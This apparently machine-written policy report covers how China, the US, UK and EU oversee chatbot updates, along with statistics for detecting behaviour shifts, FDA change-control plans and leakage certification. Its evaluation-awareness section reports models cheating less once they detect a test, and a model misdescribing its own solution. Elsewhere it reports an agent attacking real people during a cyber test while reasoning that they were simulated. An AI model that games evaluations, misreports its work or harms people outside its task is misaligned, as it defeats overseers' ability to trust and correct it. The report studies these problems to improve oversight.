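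The interim measures require companies to amend their filings when the filed information changes, but amendments seem rare. The CAC recorded one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026, while adding 133 new services. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the figures for the previous two months and mentions no changes. With more than 1,100 services on file, developers must have updated far more than one of them. Officials may hear about other updates privately, but the public register does not track versions of the services it lists.

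Changes to the prompt or the filters are even less likely to trigger a new assessment, because the rule refers to updates of the model. The standard makes some of these changes compulsory. It calls for a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated at least weekly, and for new test questions at least monthly. Companies can use the keywords to screen both training data and users' messages. A Chinese chatbot could therefore start blocking a subject the day after an event because of that event, with no change to its weights or filing number.

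An update like GPT-4o's would have violated a written Chinese standard, which lists endangering someone's mental health among its 31 risks. But a developer that expected only a subtle change, as OpenAI did, might not have considered the update important enough to reassess.

China has since added rules for humanlike AI, such as companion chatbots. Scientific American described a draft that would require companies to undergo security reviews and inform local government when they launched new humanlike tools. The tools would also have to promote core socialist values and remind users every two hours that they were talking to a machine. The final measures came out in 2026, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026).

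### How Chinese chatbots behave

The political part of the rules visibly affects how chatbots respond. Ball and Hackemann cite several studies and press reports in which DeepSeek's chatbot and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and promoted the Communist Party's positions on subjects such as Taiwan. According to Firstpost, chatbots also deflect jokes about President Xi Jinping, for instance by suggesting a different question.

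This seems to conflict with the requirement to answer questions about Chinese history. The likely explanation is that companies prepare their own question banks, so they can put Tiananmen among the questions to refuse and the Tang dynasty among the questions to answer. If so, a refusal rate below 5% shows only that the model answers the questions its developer considered safe.

Journalists from the Financial Times saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi and then replace it with a refusal. Since the model could evidently produce the criticism, Ball and Hackemann presume that a filter removed it. Evasive answers can also come from training data rather than the filing test. Western models also withhold some information when users write in simplified Chinese, because so much of the text available in that script has been through Chinese censorship.

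There is less evidence on whether the rules make chatbots safer in other ways. The CAC's notice gives totals but no test results, so outsiders can't see how often models fail or on which risks. Stu Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that specialised agencies now help companies pass what he describes as an ideological test of 2,000 questions, so a pass may partly reflect coaching. A version of his report on Magzter adds that models must pass before they go public.

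### The American order and guidance

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan and bars its developer from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

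In December, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Vought (2025), instructed them to write the principles into every new contract for a language model. They should also add the principles to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend the contract. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them too. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

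Every vendor must supply four things:

- the developer's acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Leading developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, can also request the system prompt, the kinds of answers the filters block, the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and details of the training that affects factual accuracy. One kind of bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for the best case for a tax cut and the best case against it, then check whether the model argues one side with noticeably more effort.

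Agencies can also ask about any change a developer made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government. If asked, a company would have to disclose changes it made to pass China's test and, on a plain reading, changes it made to satisfy the EU or California.

Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as weights. When they buy through a reseller, as they often do, what they can learn depends on how willing the original developer is to cooperate.

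### How agencies judge compliance

The US guidance contains no question bank and no pass mark. Each agency decides from the vendor's documents whether a model complies, so two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same model. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance does not prohibit buying any particular model and only requires the vendor to provide information. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

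After the purchase, agencies rely mainly on their own staff to find violations. By 11 March 2026 each agency had to set up a way for employees to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies should make compliance a condition of payment in the contract, and they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a confirmed violation. The Department of Energy gave its contracting officers instructions in *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05*, dated 8 May 2026.

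The guidance mentions updates only in a footnote, which says agencies should "consider" requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds enhancements, features or components to a model under contract. An agency that considers this and decides against it has still followed the guidance. Its staff could then be using a model that no longer matches the model card in the contract file, and the agency would first learn of a problem from an employee's complaint.

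Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump is a good test of these rules. If an agency had been using that version, the instruction would seem to violate the neutrality principle, because it built a political judgement into the answers and users could not readily see it. But xAI, which blamed an employee, could have argued that it had not built the judgement in "intentionally". An agency that had obtained the system prompt at purchase would have had the old text, and could have asked for the new one only if somebody noticed the change.

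The principles cover GPT-4o's flattery less clearly. A model violates truth-seeking if it tells a user that a false belief is true, but it may not if it calls a reckless plan brave, since that is hardly an answer to a factual question.

### Two kinds of power

The two systems differ on each of the four conditions for oversight, but the table below is not a ranking.

| | China: services for the public | United States: models that agencies buy |
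|---|---|---|
| Notice | Filing before launch; in-house reassessment after "important" updates | Documents at purchase; later disclosures only if the contract requires them |
| Access | Test accounts with and without moderation; power to demand explanations of data and algorithms | Vendors' documents, with more on request; normally no weights |
| Standard | 31 risks with question banks and pass marks | Two principles with no common test |
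| Ability to act | Refuse a filing, order corrections, suspend a service, block a foreign one | Demand a correction, end the contract |

China's officials have more access and a much more definite standard than US agencies do. They use both to decide what hundreds of millions of people can read, including about the officials themselves. When a US agency rejects a model, the decision affects its own staff and the people it serves, but anyone else can keep using the model. Ball and Hackemann think the US constitution would probably stop the government from censoring private models, and the guidance expressly excludes rules for AI use outside government.

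The federal government is still a big customer, so its preferences could affect the models that other customers use. Ball and Hackemann argue that developers may apply the strictest government's rules to all users, because maintaining a different model for each region is expensive. Their argument is about national censorship laws, but a developer might reason the same way about federal contracts. This is less likely while the guidance calls for documents and sets no test that would force a change in the model.

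### The censorship objection

Ball and Hackemann argue more broadly that the methods developers use to make a model safe work equally well for any purpose. The same methods can train a model to refuse to give bomb-making instructions or to refuse to answer questions about a massacre, depending on who chooses the values.

Ball and Hackemann describe filtering the training data as the most expensive method and the one with the deepest effect, since a model can't output facts it wasn't trained on. Post-training costs less and its effects last, although determined users can sometimes get around it. System prompts and filters are cheap and fast, but their effects are shallow. Governments and the companies that build the models are the two groups that could misuse these methods on a large scale. Ball and Hackemann cite China as an example of a government doing so and Musk's changes to Grok as an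 example of a company doing so.

Since all training of this kind suppresses some answers, Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary safety work. They count training as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it. By this test, the ban on harming China's national image is misuse and the ban on discrimination by age is not, though both are in the same standard and a company checks them with the same question bank. The instruction about Musk and Trump is misuse by the second criterion. Ball and Hackemann accept that other cases, such as where free speech ends and hate speech begins, depend on the views of the person judging.

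The argument applies to oversight of updates as well as to training. A regulator that receives notice of every change, tests the model without its filters and can order a correction has most of what it needs to check for either sycophancy or dissent. A later government would only have to add questions to the question bank, and China's monthly revisions show how routine such additions can become.

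Governments can censor without such refined tools by banning a model outright, as China has in effect done with Western ones. Ball and Hackemann include this point among the views opposed to theirs. But a ban is obvious to everyone it affects, whereas a user may never notice that a chatbot has left something out.

### Safeguards against misuse

Publishing the standard lets people see what officials are checking and object to it. Publication alone is not enough, because China publishes its standard too. Much of the substance is in the test questions and keyword lists, which companies give to officials. To keep developers from training their models to pass, a government could publish each set of questions only after retiring it. The public would then see what the test covered after a delay of a few months.

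A second safeguard is to have several testers who do not answer to the same authority. In China, the provincial office and the CAC belong to one hierarchy, so the second review does not guard against political bias in the first. If a university, a charity and a public laboratory all tested a model and only the laboratory found it biased, people would have reason to examine the laboratory's questions. Ball and Hackemann want companies to open their training policies and data at least to independent auditors. For countries where the state itself is the problem, they propose public benchmarks that anyone can run without the company's help. Existing benchmarks of this kind mostly cover Chinese censorship, historical figures or the left–right politics of one country.

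They also want many competing models, because they think no single model will ever be neutral. Competition protects people well against a company like xAI, whose users can switch to another chatbot, but much less against a government that can block the alternatives.

A government could also have its testers check only whether models comply with existing law or with developers' own promises. Limiting tests to existing law keeps officials from inventing new values, and in a country with independent courts, a developer can challenge an order that goes too far. But this limit does not protect against censorship when the law itself requires it, as Article 4 of China's measures does.

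A government could check only whether a company's model does what the company told the public it would do, much as consumer protection law does for other products. The company would then choose the values, not the government. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, so a regulator with this narrow task could have acted on the GPT-4o update without taking a position on flattery. The weakness is that a company can promise very little. It could also openly promise a partisan chatbot and pass every test, although its users would at least know the chatbot was partisan.

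## Whether public authorities can test new versions fast enough

Even if a regulator only checks whether a model does what its developer promised, it needs staff who can finish testing the model before the developer replaces it. The public bodies most likely to do this work are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU's AI Office.

### Staff, money and access

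AISI, a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. DSIT (2026) reported in July that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar number of systems for two years of work, or about 15 a year.

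CAISI has about $15 million this year, a third of it from a loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The think tank IFP considers CAISI's budget too small for its tasks, and a bill in Congress would raise it only to $20 million.

Neither body can force a company to provide a model, so companies also decide how long the testers have before a release. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI got its access back after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

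AISI had also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an AI agent in one of its July cyber tests tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. The September models came out during the pause. AISI resumed most testing only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

CAISI has had trouble getting its findings used and published. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government took the model offline, but that its results had little influence on the decision. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for publication to resume, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). CAISI's website does list an assessment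 of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the ban may have ended or may not have covered foreign models.

AISI tests leading systems before and after launch, and CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI include post-deployment assessments, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These arrangements allow both bodies to test updates but don't commit them to testing each one. At 15 systems a year, AISI can't have tested more than a small share of updates.

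| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand a model | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Before release | Models that companies choose to share | Models that companies choose to share | A report from companies that signed the EU's code, due by the release |
| After release | Tests of leading systems | Assessments under voluntary agreements | Updated reports on changes that undermine the safety case, and its own tests |
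| Main subjects | Cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, control of AI systems, influence on people | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models | Four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation |

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position, but a company can deliver its report on launch day, which leaves the Office no time to test the new version beforehand.

All three authorities pay little attention to how models behave in everyday use. CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks" to national security, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name. CAISI's work on influence concerns models from rival countries, so it would have had little reason to examine GPT-4o for flattery. AISI comes closer to testing everyday behaviour with RealityTest, introduced in June 2026, which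 checks in five languages whether an AI system admits to being one when a user asks. An authority could run that test on every new version of a chatbot.

Legal powers don't guarantee speed either. By October 2026, ten developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, had changed their data protection practices or promised to after the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) intervened. *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, published by Privacy Laws & Business, mostly gives examples that concern documents. Anthropic had rewritten a privacy policy to explain why it processes personal data at each stage of building a model, while Apple had so far only said that it would update its paperwork. The ICO was reviewing each company's practices as a whole, and an authority that had to repeat such a review for every update would need a much faster procedure.

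### How many testers a year of updates would need

The Future Society studied 143 changelogs from five companies covering 16 months, or about 107 a year. If testing one update took ten person-weeks and a tester worked 45 weeks a year, testing a year's updates would take 1,070 person-weeks, or about 24 full-time staff.

Both the number of updates and the ten weeks are open to argument. The table shows how many full-time testers other assumptions would require.

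| Updates tested in a year | 2 person-weeks each | 10 person-weeks each | 30 person-weeks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 (only the 61% that The Future Society thought could increase systemic risk) | 3 | 15 | 44 |
| 107 (one update per changelog, five companies) | 5 | 24 | 71 |
| 193 (nine companies at the same rate) | 9 | 43 | 129 |
| 500 (several updates per changelog) | 22 | 111 | 333 |

Twenty-four testers would be just under a quarter of AISI's technical staff. At an assumed £150,000 a year each, they would cost £3.6 million, or about 5% of its budget. If the three-to-one ratio between the two bodies also holds for technical staff, CAISI has around 30, and the same job would occupy most of them.

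The work therefore looks feasible for a government that wants it done, at least on the middle assumptions. But ten person-weeks would allow only a much narrower check than AISI gives a new model. If AISI's technical staff did nothing but test 15 systems a year, each system would get 300 person-weeks. The same people also do research, so the true figure must be far lower, but it is unlikely to be as low as ten.

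AISI warned in July that cheap evaluations can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An attack may succeed only after a model has worked on it for a long time, so a tester with a small computing budget may never see it succeed. Checks for flattery or political slant consist mostly of short conversations, so a tester can run more of them on a small budget.

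Annual averages also don't account for timing. Five people would need two weeks to complete a test that takes ten person-weeks, and OpenAI had withdrawn the faulty GPT-4o within two weeks of releasing it. Ten people could finish in one week if the work divides neatly. But companies don't space their releases evenly. Testing the three models released on 22 September within a week would have required 30 people, more than the 24 who could handle the year's work if it arrived evenly.

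### How to tell whether a model's values moved

Suppose an authority wants to know whether an update has made a chatbot more likely to encourage people to stop taking prescribed medicine. A tester writes many prompts in which a user is considering stopping, gives each prompt to the old and new versions under the same settings, and counts how many of each version's answers encourage the user to stop. The tester needs access to the old version, or at least its stored answers to the same prompts.

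If the rate rises from 2% in the old version to 4% in the new one, the difference may be luck. The number of answers needed from each version to rule that out is approximately:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Setting a to 1.96 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm, and setting b to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real change. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 answers per version.

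An authority would usually test more than one behaviour. If it tests 100 and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it should expect about five false alarms from an update that changed nothing. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 100, which leaves a 0.05% risk for each behaviour. That raises *a* to 3.48 and the number of answers needed to about 2,700 per version for each behaviour.

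| Change in the rate | Answers per version, one behaviour | Answers per version for each of 100 behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 80 | 190 |
| 2% to 10% | 135 | 320 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 2,700 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 | 9,100 |

Large changes are easy to find. A few hundred well-chosen prompts would probably expose an update that makes a model flatter people in half of its answers. Rare behaviours take many more prompts to measure, yet they can matter more. If a chatbot has a million conversations a day about medicines, and the share containing a bad answer rises from 2% to 4%, 20,000 more conversations a day will contain one.

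Small differences between high pass rates are also hard to detect. Guo and Wolfe's 596 conversations were too few to distinguish a pass rate of 89% from one of 87%. By the same formula, a tester would need about 4,100 conversations per version to do so reliably.

Using the same prompts for both versions can reduce the number of prompts needed, because the tester can look only at those on which the versions differ. In the best case, the new version fails on every prompt the old one failed on and on a further 2% of prompts, and about 390 prompts are enough to detect the rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%. If the two versions fail on unrelated prompts, the tester still needs about 1,140.

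The prompts also have to be varied, because asking one question 1,140 times shows little about how the model answers questions on medicines in general. British guidance for public bodies recommends running the same prompt several times, according to *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which compares UK and EU documents on testing AI in public services. Repetition can show that a model is inconsistent, but a handful of runs can't detect a change of two percentage points. Another UK framework gives an illustrative threshold of more than 80% acceptable answers. A chatbot whose rate of bad answers doubled from 2% to 4% would meet that threshold both before and after the change.

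### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it does with ordinary users. A small experiment on two successive Claude models, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), gives reason to doubt that. On a task that made cheating easy, Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. When a line at the start of the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.1 still cheated in 53% of runs, but Fable 5.2 did so in only 7%.

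The newer model was therefore 23 points better without that line and 46 points better with it. A tester whose prompts revealed the test would have measured twice the improvement. Peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison rests on a single artificial task. It also covered only cheating, and the result may not carry over to flattery or political bias.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic's own audits looked instead for cases in which awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic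 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Comparisons between versions can mislead when one recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose two versions both give bad advice in 4% of real conversations but give none when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises 30% of tests and the new one 90%, the tester will measure bad advice in 2.8% and 0.4% of answers, respectively. The new version will look seven times safer, although users get bad advice equally often from both. Testing more answers would make the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion.

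Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use, so testers cannot correct their results by assuming that models always behave better in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misread what a test was for. Simply telling a model about the test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

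These results may fit with peralice's. The added line mentioned that the benchmark measures behaviour, so it revealed something of the test's purpose as well as its existence. If that explanation is right, testers should worry less about whether a model can detect a test than about whether it can infer what the examiner wants. The purpose of a question about a politically sensitive event is fairly obvious when it appears in a list of similar questions. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests. A pass in China's filing test may therefore be weaker evidence of how a model answers in everyday use than the pass mark suggests.

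After AISI's July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A regulator could reasonably investigate on this basis. But Hsu and Arnesen's findings suggest that a fault can also occur more often in a test than in real use, so the rate in a test is a poor basis for a fine.

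More realistic tests would help. AISI has built a tool on Petri, an open-source testing program, that simulates realistic working environments to give models fewer clues that they are being tested. Testers could also use prompts modelled on real conversations, mix them with ordinary requests and send them through normal accounts. Hidden tests of this kind are easier after release, because a company that lends AISI a model before release knows who is using it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives another reason to continue testing after release, arguing that tests before deployment can't fully anticipate how a system will behave in complex social and technical settings.

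The most direct check is to compare test results with a sample of real conversations, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI could do this because it has the conversations. A public authority would need the company's cooperation or the legal power to obtain them. It would also need strong privacy protection, because people tell chatbots about their health, families and politics.

### Automated grading

Paying people to grade a model's answers costs more than generating them. To test 100 behaviours at 2,700 answers each, a tester needs 270,000 answers from every new version, even if it has saved the old version's answers. At 500 tokens per answer and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, generating them would cost $1,350. If a person spent one minute grading each answer, the job would take 4,500 hours, or about 112 working weeks. Doing this for 107 updates a year would take nearly 270 full-time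 graders, more than double AISI's reported technical staff.

Another AI model can do most of the grading, as in Guo and Wolfe's test. Suppose the grader catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. If 4% of the answers are bad, it will flag about 17,500 of the 270,000. A person can review those in a little over seven weeks, which is within the ten person-weeks originally estimated. This review catches the false alarms but not the bad answers the grader missed, so someone should also read a random sample of those it passed.

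Without the review, the same grader would report a rise from 2% to 4% as one from about 4.7% to 6.5%, because its mistakes would be mixed in with the real faults. The tester would then need about 2,740 answers per version for a single behaviour, instead of 1,140.

Collecting more answers doesn't correct for a grader that treats the two versions differently. If an update makes a chatbot warmer, a grader that mistakes warmth for flattery will report more flattery in the new version even if it is no more flattering. If a tester rents a commercial model to grade answers in March and again in June, the grader may also have changed in between, and the tester may mistake that for a change in the chatbot. The tester can avoid this by regrading both sets of answers at the same time, or by running an open-weight grader on the authority's own computers.

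Human reviewers can be less reliable than automated graders. Peralice skimmed some runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, read Fable 5.2's account of its work, and at first suspected bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the grader was right and the model had misdescribed its solution. A reviewer with one minute per answer could easily make the same mistake.

### Sharing the work

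Ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and several use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. In May 2026 AISI agreed to cooperate with Australia's institute, and in June it agreed to cooperate with Germany. If ten institutes divided the 107 updates between them, each would need only two or three testers. They could all test a few of the same models and compare results to see whether any institute's methods gave unusual ones.

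Countries will not agree on every standard, but their institutes could still share the 270,000 answers from a new version and each grade them by its own published standard. A government that wanted to add questions about its own politics could pay for those itself.

When more institutes share a set of secret questions, a developer is more likely to obtain them and train a model to pass. A mistake in shared software would also affect every institute at once. Each institute therefore has reason to keep some questions and methods of its own, although this would reduce the savings from sharing.

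Governments would also have to test at the same time. In September the White House wanted American agencies to finish before AISI began. If three governments tested one after another and each took 17 days, the last would finish after 51 days, and the company might well have replaced that version by then.

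## Declaring changes in advance: medical device rules and an experiment on language models

Public testers would have less to do if developers had to declare what an update would change and show that it changed nothing else. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a similar scheme for medical devices that use AI. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device and, once the FDA has authorised both, make the planned changes without asking again. In November 2026 two researchers tested a stricter version of the idea on language models.

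### What a device maker declares

The maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Congress wrote the exception for planned changes into law in December 2022. The agency explains what a plan should contain in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and FDA (2025) reissued the guidance with the same three parts:

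- a description of each planned change, including how often the maker expects to make it and whether every hospital will get the same version
- a protocol for making and testing the changes, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, of how the changes affect one another and of their combined effect

OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o in April 2025 shows why the combined effect matters, since each part of that update had looked beneficial by itself.

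The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker has to keep test data separate from training data, and compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. Without the comparison to the original, a device could lose one point of accuracy in each of ten updates, pass every time and end up ten points worse. If a new version misses a pass mark, the maker must record the failure and cannot release the change unless it can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan and test again.

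The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical devices.

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while still catching nearly as many emergencies | Advertising that the retrained model can predict an emergency before it begins |
| Skin lesion analysis | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet set minimums | Using heat-sensing cameras, or offering the tool directly to patients |
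| Feeding tube check on X-rays | Finding more misplaced tubes, and supporting more X-ray machines | Also looking for collapsed lungs |
| Ventilator settings | Improving advice for one group of patients, using the agreed tests | The same improvement, judged against a different reference standard |

In the first example, retraining gave the model an ability nobody had planned. The maker has to go back to the FDA before selling the monitor for the new use, even though the model still performs its original task as well as before.

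The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device unlawful to sell, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop sales. The agency also recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and how users will learn of each update. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had a plan, and 15 of those were in radiology.

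### An update to lung-scan software

IMVARIA, a company in Berkeley, California, used a plan to update Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Version 1, which the FDA authorised in 2024, uses only a chest CT scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. If these data are missing, the software uses version 1.

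*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan had specified in advance that version 2 could be at most 10 percentage points worse than version 1 at recognising the disease (sensitivity) and at recognising its absence (specificity). Some of the researchers work at IMVARIA.

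Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. Allowing for chance, version 2 might have been up to 1.2 points worse on sensitivity and 0.5 points worse on specificity, both well within the margin. The two versions agreed on 96.7% of patients and gave different answers for the other ten. The published rates imply that version 2 was right for eight of those ten and version 1 for two.

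The evidence for this update is far better than anything outsiders have for a chatbot update. One weakness is that IMVARIA reused the 300 patients from the study behind the first authorisation. This makes the comparison more precise, but a company that did it for every new version could gradually fit its software to those patients.

### Why the scheme suits a chatbot less well

Fibresolve answers one question about one kind of scan, and doctors can establish the right answer using surgical tissue, which was available for 94.7% of the patients in the test. A general chatbot has no comparably defined use, and many of the questions it receives have no agreed right answer. Its maker could declare a plan to retrain the model to sound warmer, but would struggle to set pass marks for every kind of conversation the change might affect.

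Pass marks declared in advance would not have stopped the GPT-4o update either, because it did well on OpenAI's usual tests and none of the company's launch tests covered flattery.

Another difficulty is that changing an authorised plan generally requires a new submission to the FDA. The delay may be tolerable for lung software but not for a company that revises its chatbot twice in a month.

A medical device that runs on another company's language model faces a further problem if the supplier changes the model without announcing it. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan is not blanket permission for "unrestricted model replacement". Such a change could therefore put the device outside its plan.

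The FDA is still deciding how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how to assess these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper proposed sorting them by how independently they act and how serious a wrong answer would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). American and British regulators were still discussing rules better suited to generative AI in October, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

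### Declared regions and leakage

A promise to change only certain behaviour is worth little unless someone can check that the rest stayed the same. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) point out that both the FDA's plans and the EU's exemption for planned changes depend on evidence of this. They know of no existing method that supplies such evidence for language models, and they propose one.

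Before training, the developer writes a rule that sorts every possible input into those the update is meant to affect and those it is not. The rule can be a list of topics, a description that a fixed AI judge applies, or a score with a cut-off. The developer publishes a hash of the rule, so that it can't redraw the region later to fit whatever the update turned out to change. After training, a tester gives the same inputs to the old and new models and compares their decisions. Leakage is the share of decisions that changed outside the declared region:

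leakage = (inputs outside the region on which the decision changed) / (all inputs outside the region)

The tester does not need to know the right answers, because leakage only compares one model with the other. A company can therefore measure it on ordinary, ungraded traffic. A leakage result has to include the size of the declared region, because a developer that declared all its traffic would have no leakage even though it had promised nothing.

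One of Usama and Qadir's updates taught a model to file science and technology news under business, as an organisation with its own filing rules might want. The declared region, questions about the topic of a news article, made up 8.9% of the traffic. On Qwen, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, the update changed 23.7% of decisions inside the region and 21.8% of those outside it.

Out of 10,000 inputs, 890 would fall inside the region the developer declared and 9,110 outside it. The update would change about 211 decisions inside the region and 1,986 outside it, so fewer than one in ten of its changes would be in the declared region.

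### Why a limit on total change does not work

A regulator might prefer a simpler rule that limits how many decisions an update may change altogether. Some statistical methods for checking updates work this way, while model equality tests such as Gao and colleagues' ask whether two models differ at all. Every useful update would fail an equality test, and many would fail a strict limit on total change. If m is the region's share of traffic, then:

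total change = m × (change rate inside the region) + (1 − m) × leakage

For the news update with no leakage, this gives 0.089 × 0.237 + 0.911 × 0, or 2.1%. A 2% limit would therefore reject the update even if it did exactly what the developer declared. A 5% limit would allow it, but a different update that barely changed its own region could then make nearly all of the permitted change outside that region.

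Accuracy tests can miss leakage too. When Usama and Qadir trained Qwen on medical questions, its accuracy on all other subjects rose by 1.1 points, but the update changed 9.9% of its decisions on those subjects, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong. The gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average, but the new right answers would not have helped people who got the new wrong ones.

### The certification test

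A tester can't check every input, so they have to draw a conclusion from a sample. An ordinary statistical test becomes unreliable if the tester looks at the results as they come in and stops once they seem good enough. In a simulation with a leakage limit of 2% and an intended error rate of 5%, repeatedly recalculating an ordinary bound wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was right at the limit.

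Usama and Qadir use a sequential test, which stays valid however often the tester looks. The tester takes random inputs from outside the region, none of which the developer used to train or select the update. After t inputs, S of which produced a changed decision, the tester can rule out a leakage rate p if:

C × p^S × (1 − p)^(t − S) ≤ α / (t + 1)

The left side is the probability of seeing exactly S changes in t inputs if the true rate is p. C is the number of ways to arrange S changes among t inputs, and α is the accepted risk of a false certificate. The tester can certify the update for 5% after ruling out every leakage rate of 5% or higher.

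The simplest case is one in which no decision changes. Then S is 0, C is 1, and with both p and α at 0.05 the condition becomes:

0.95^t ≤ 0.05 / (t + 1)

| Inputs tested, with no changes | 0.95^t | 0.05 / (t + 1) | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00592 | 0.00050 | No |
| 157 | 0.000318 | 0.000316 | No |
| 158 | 0.000302 | 0.000314 | Yes |

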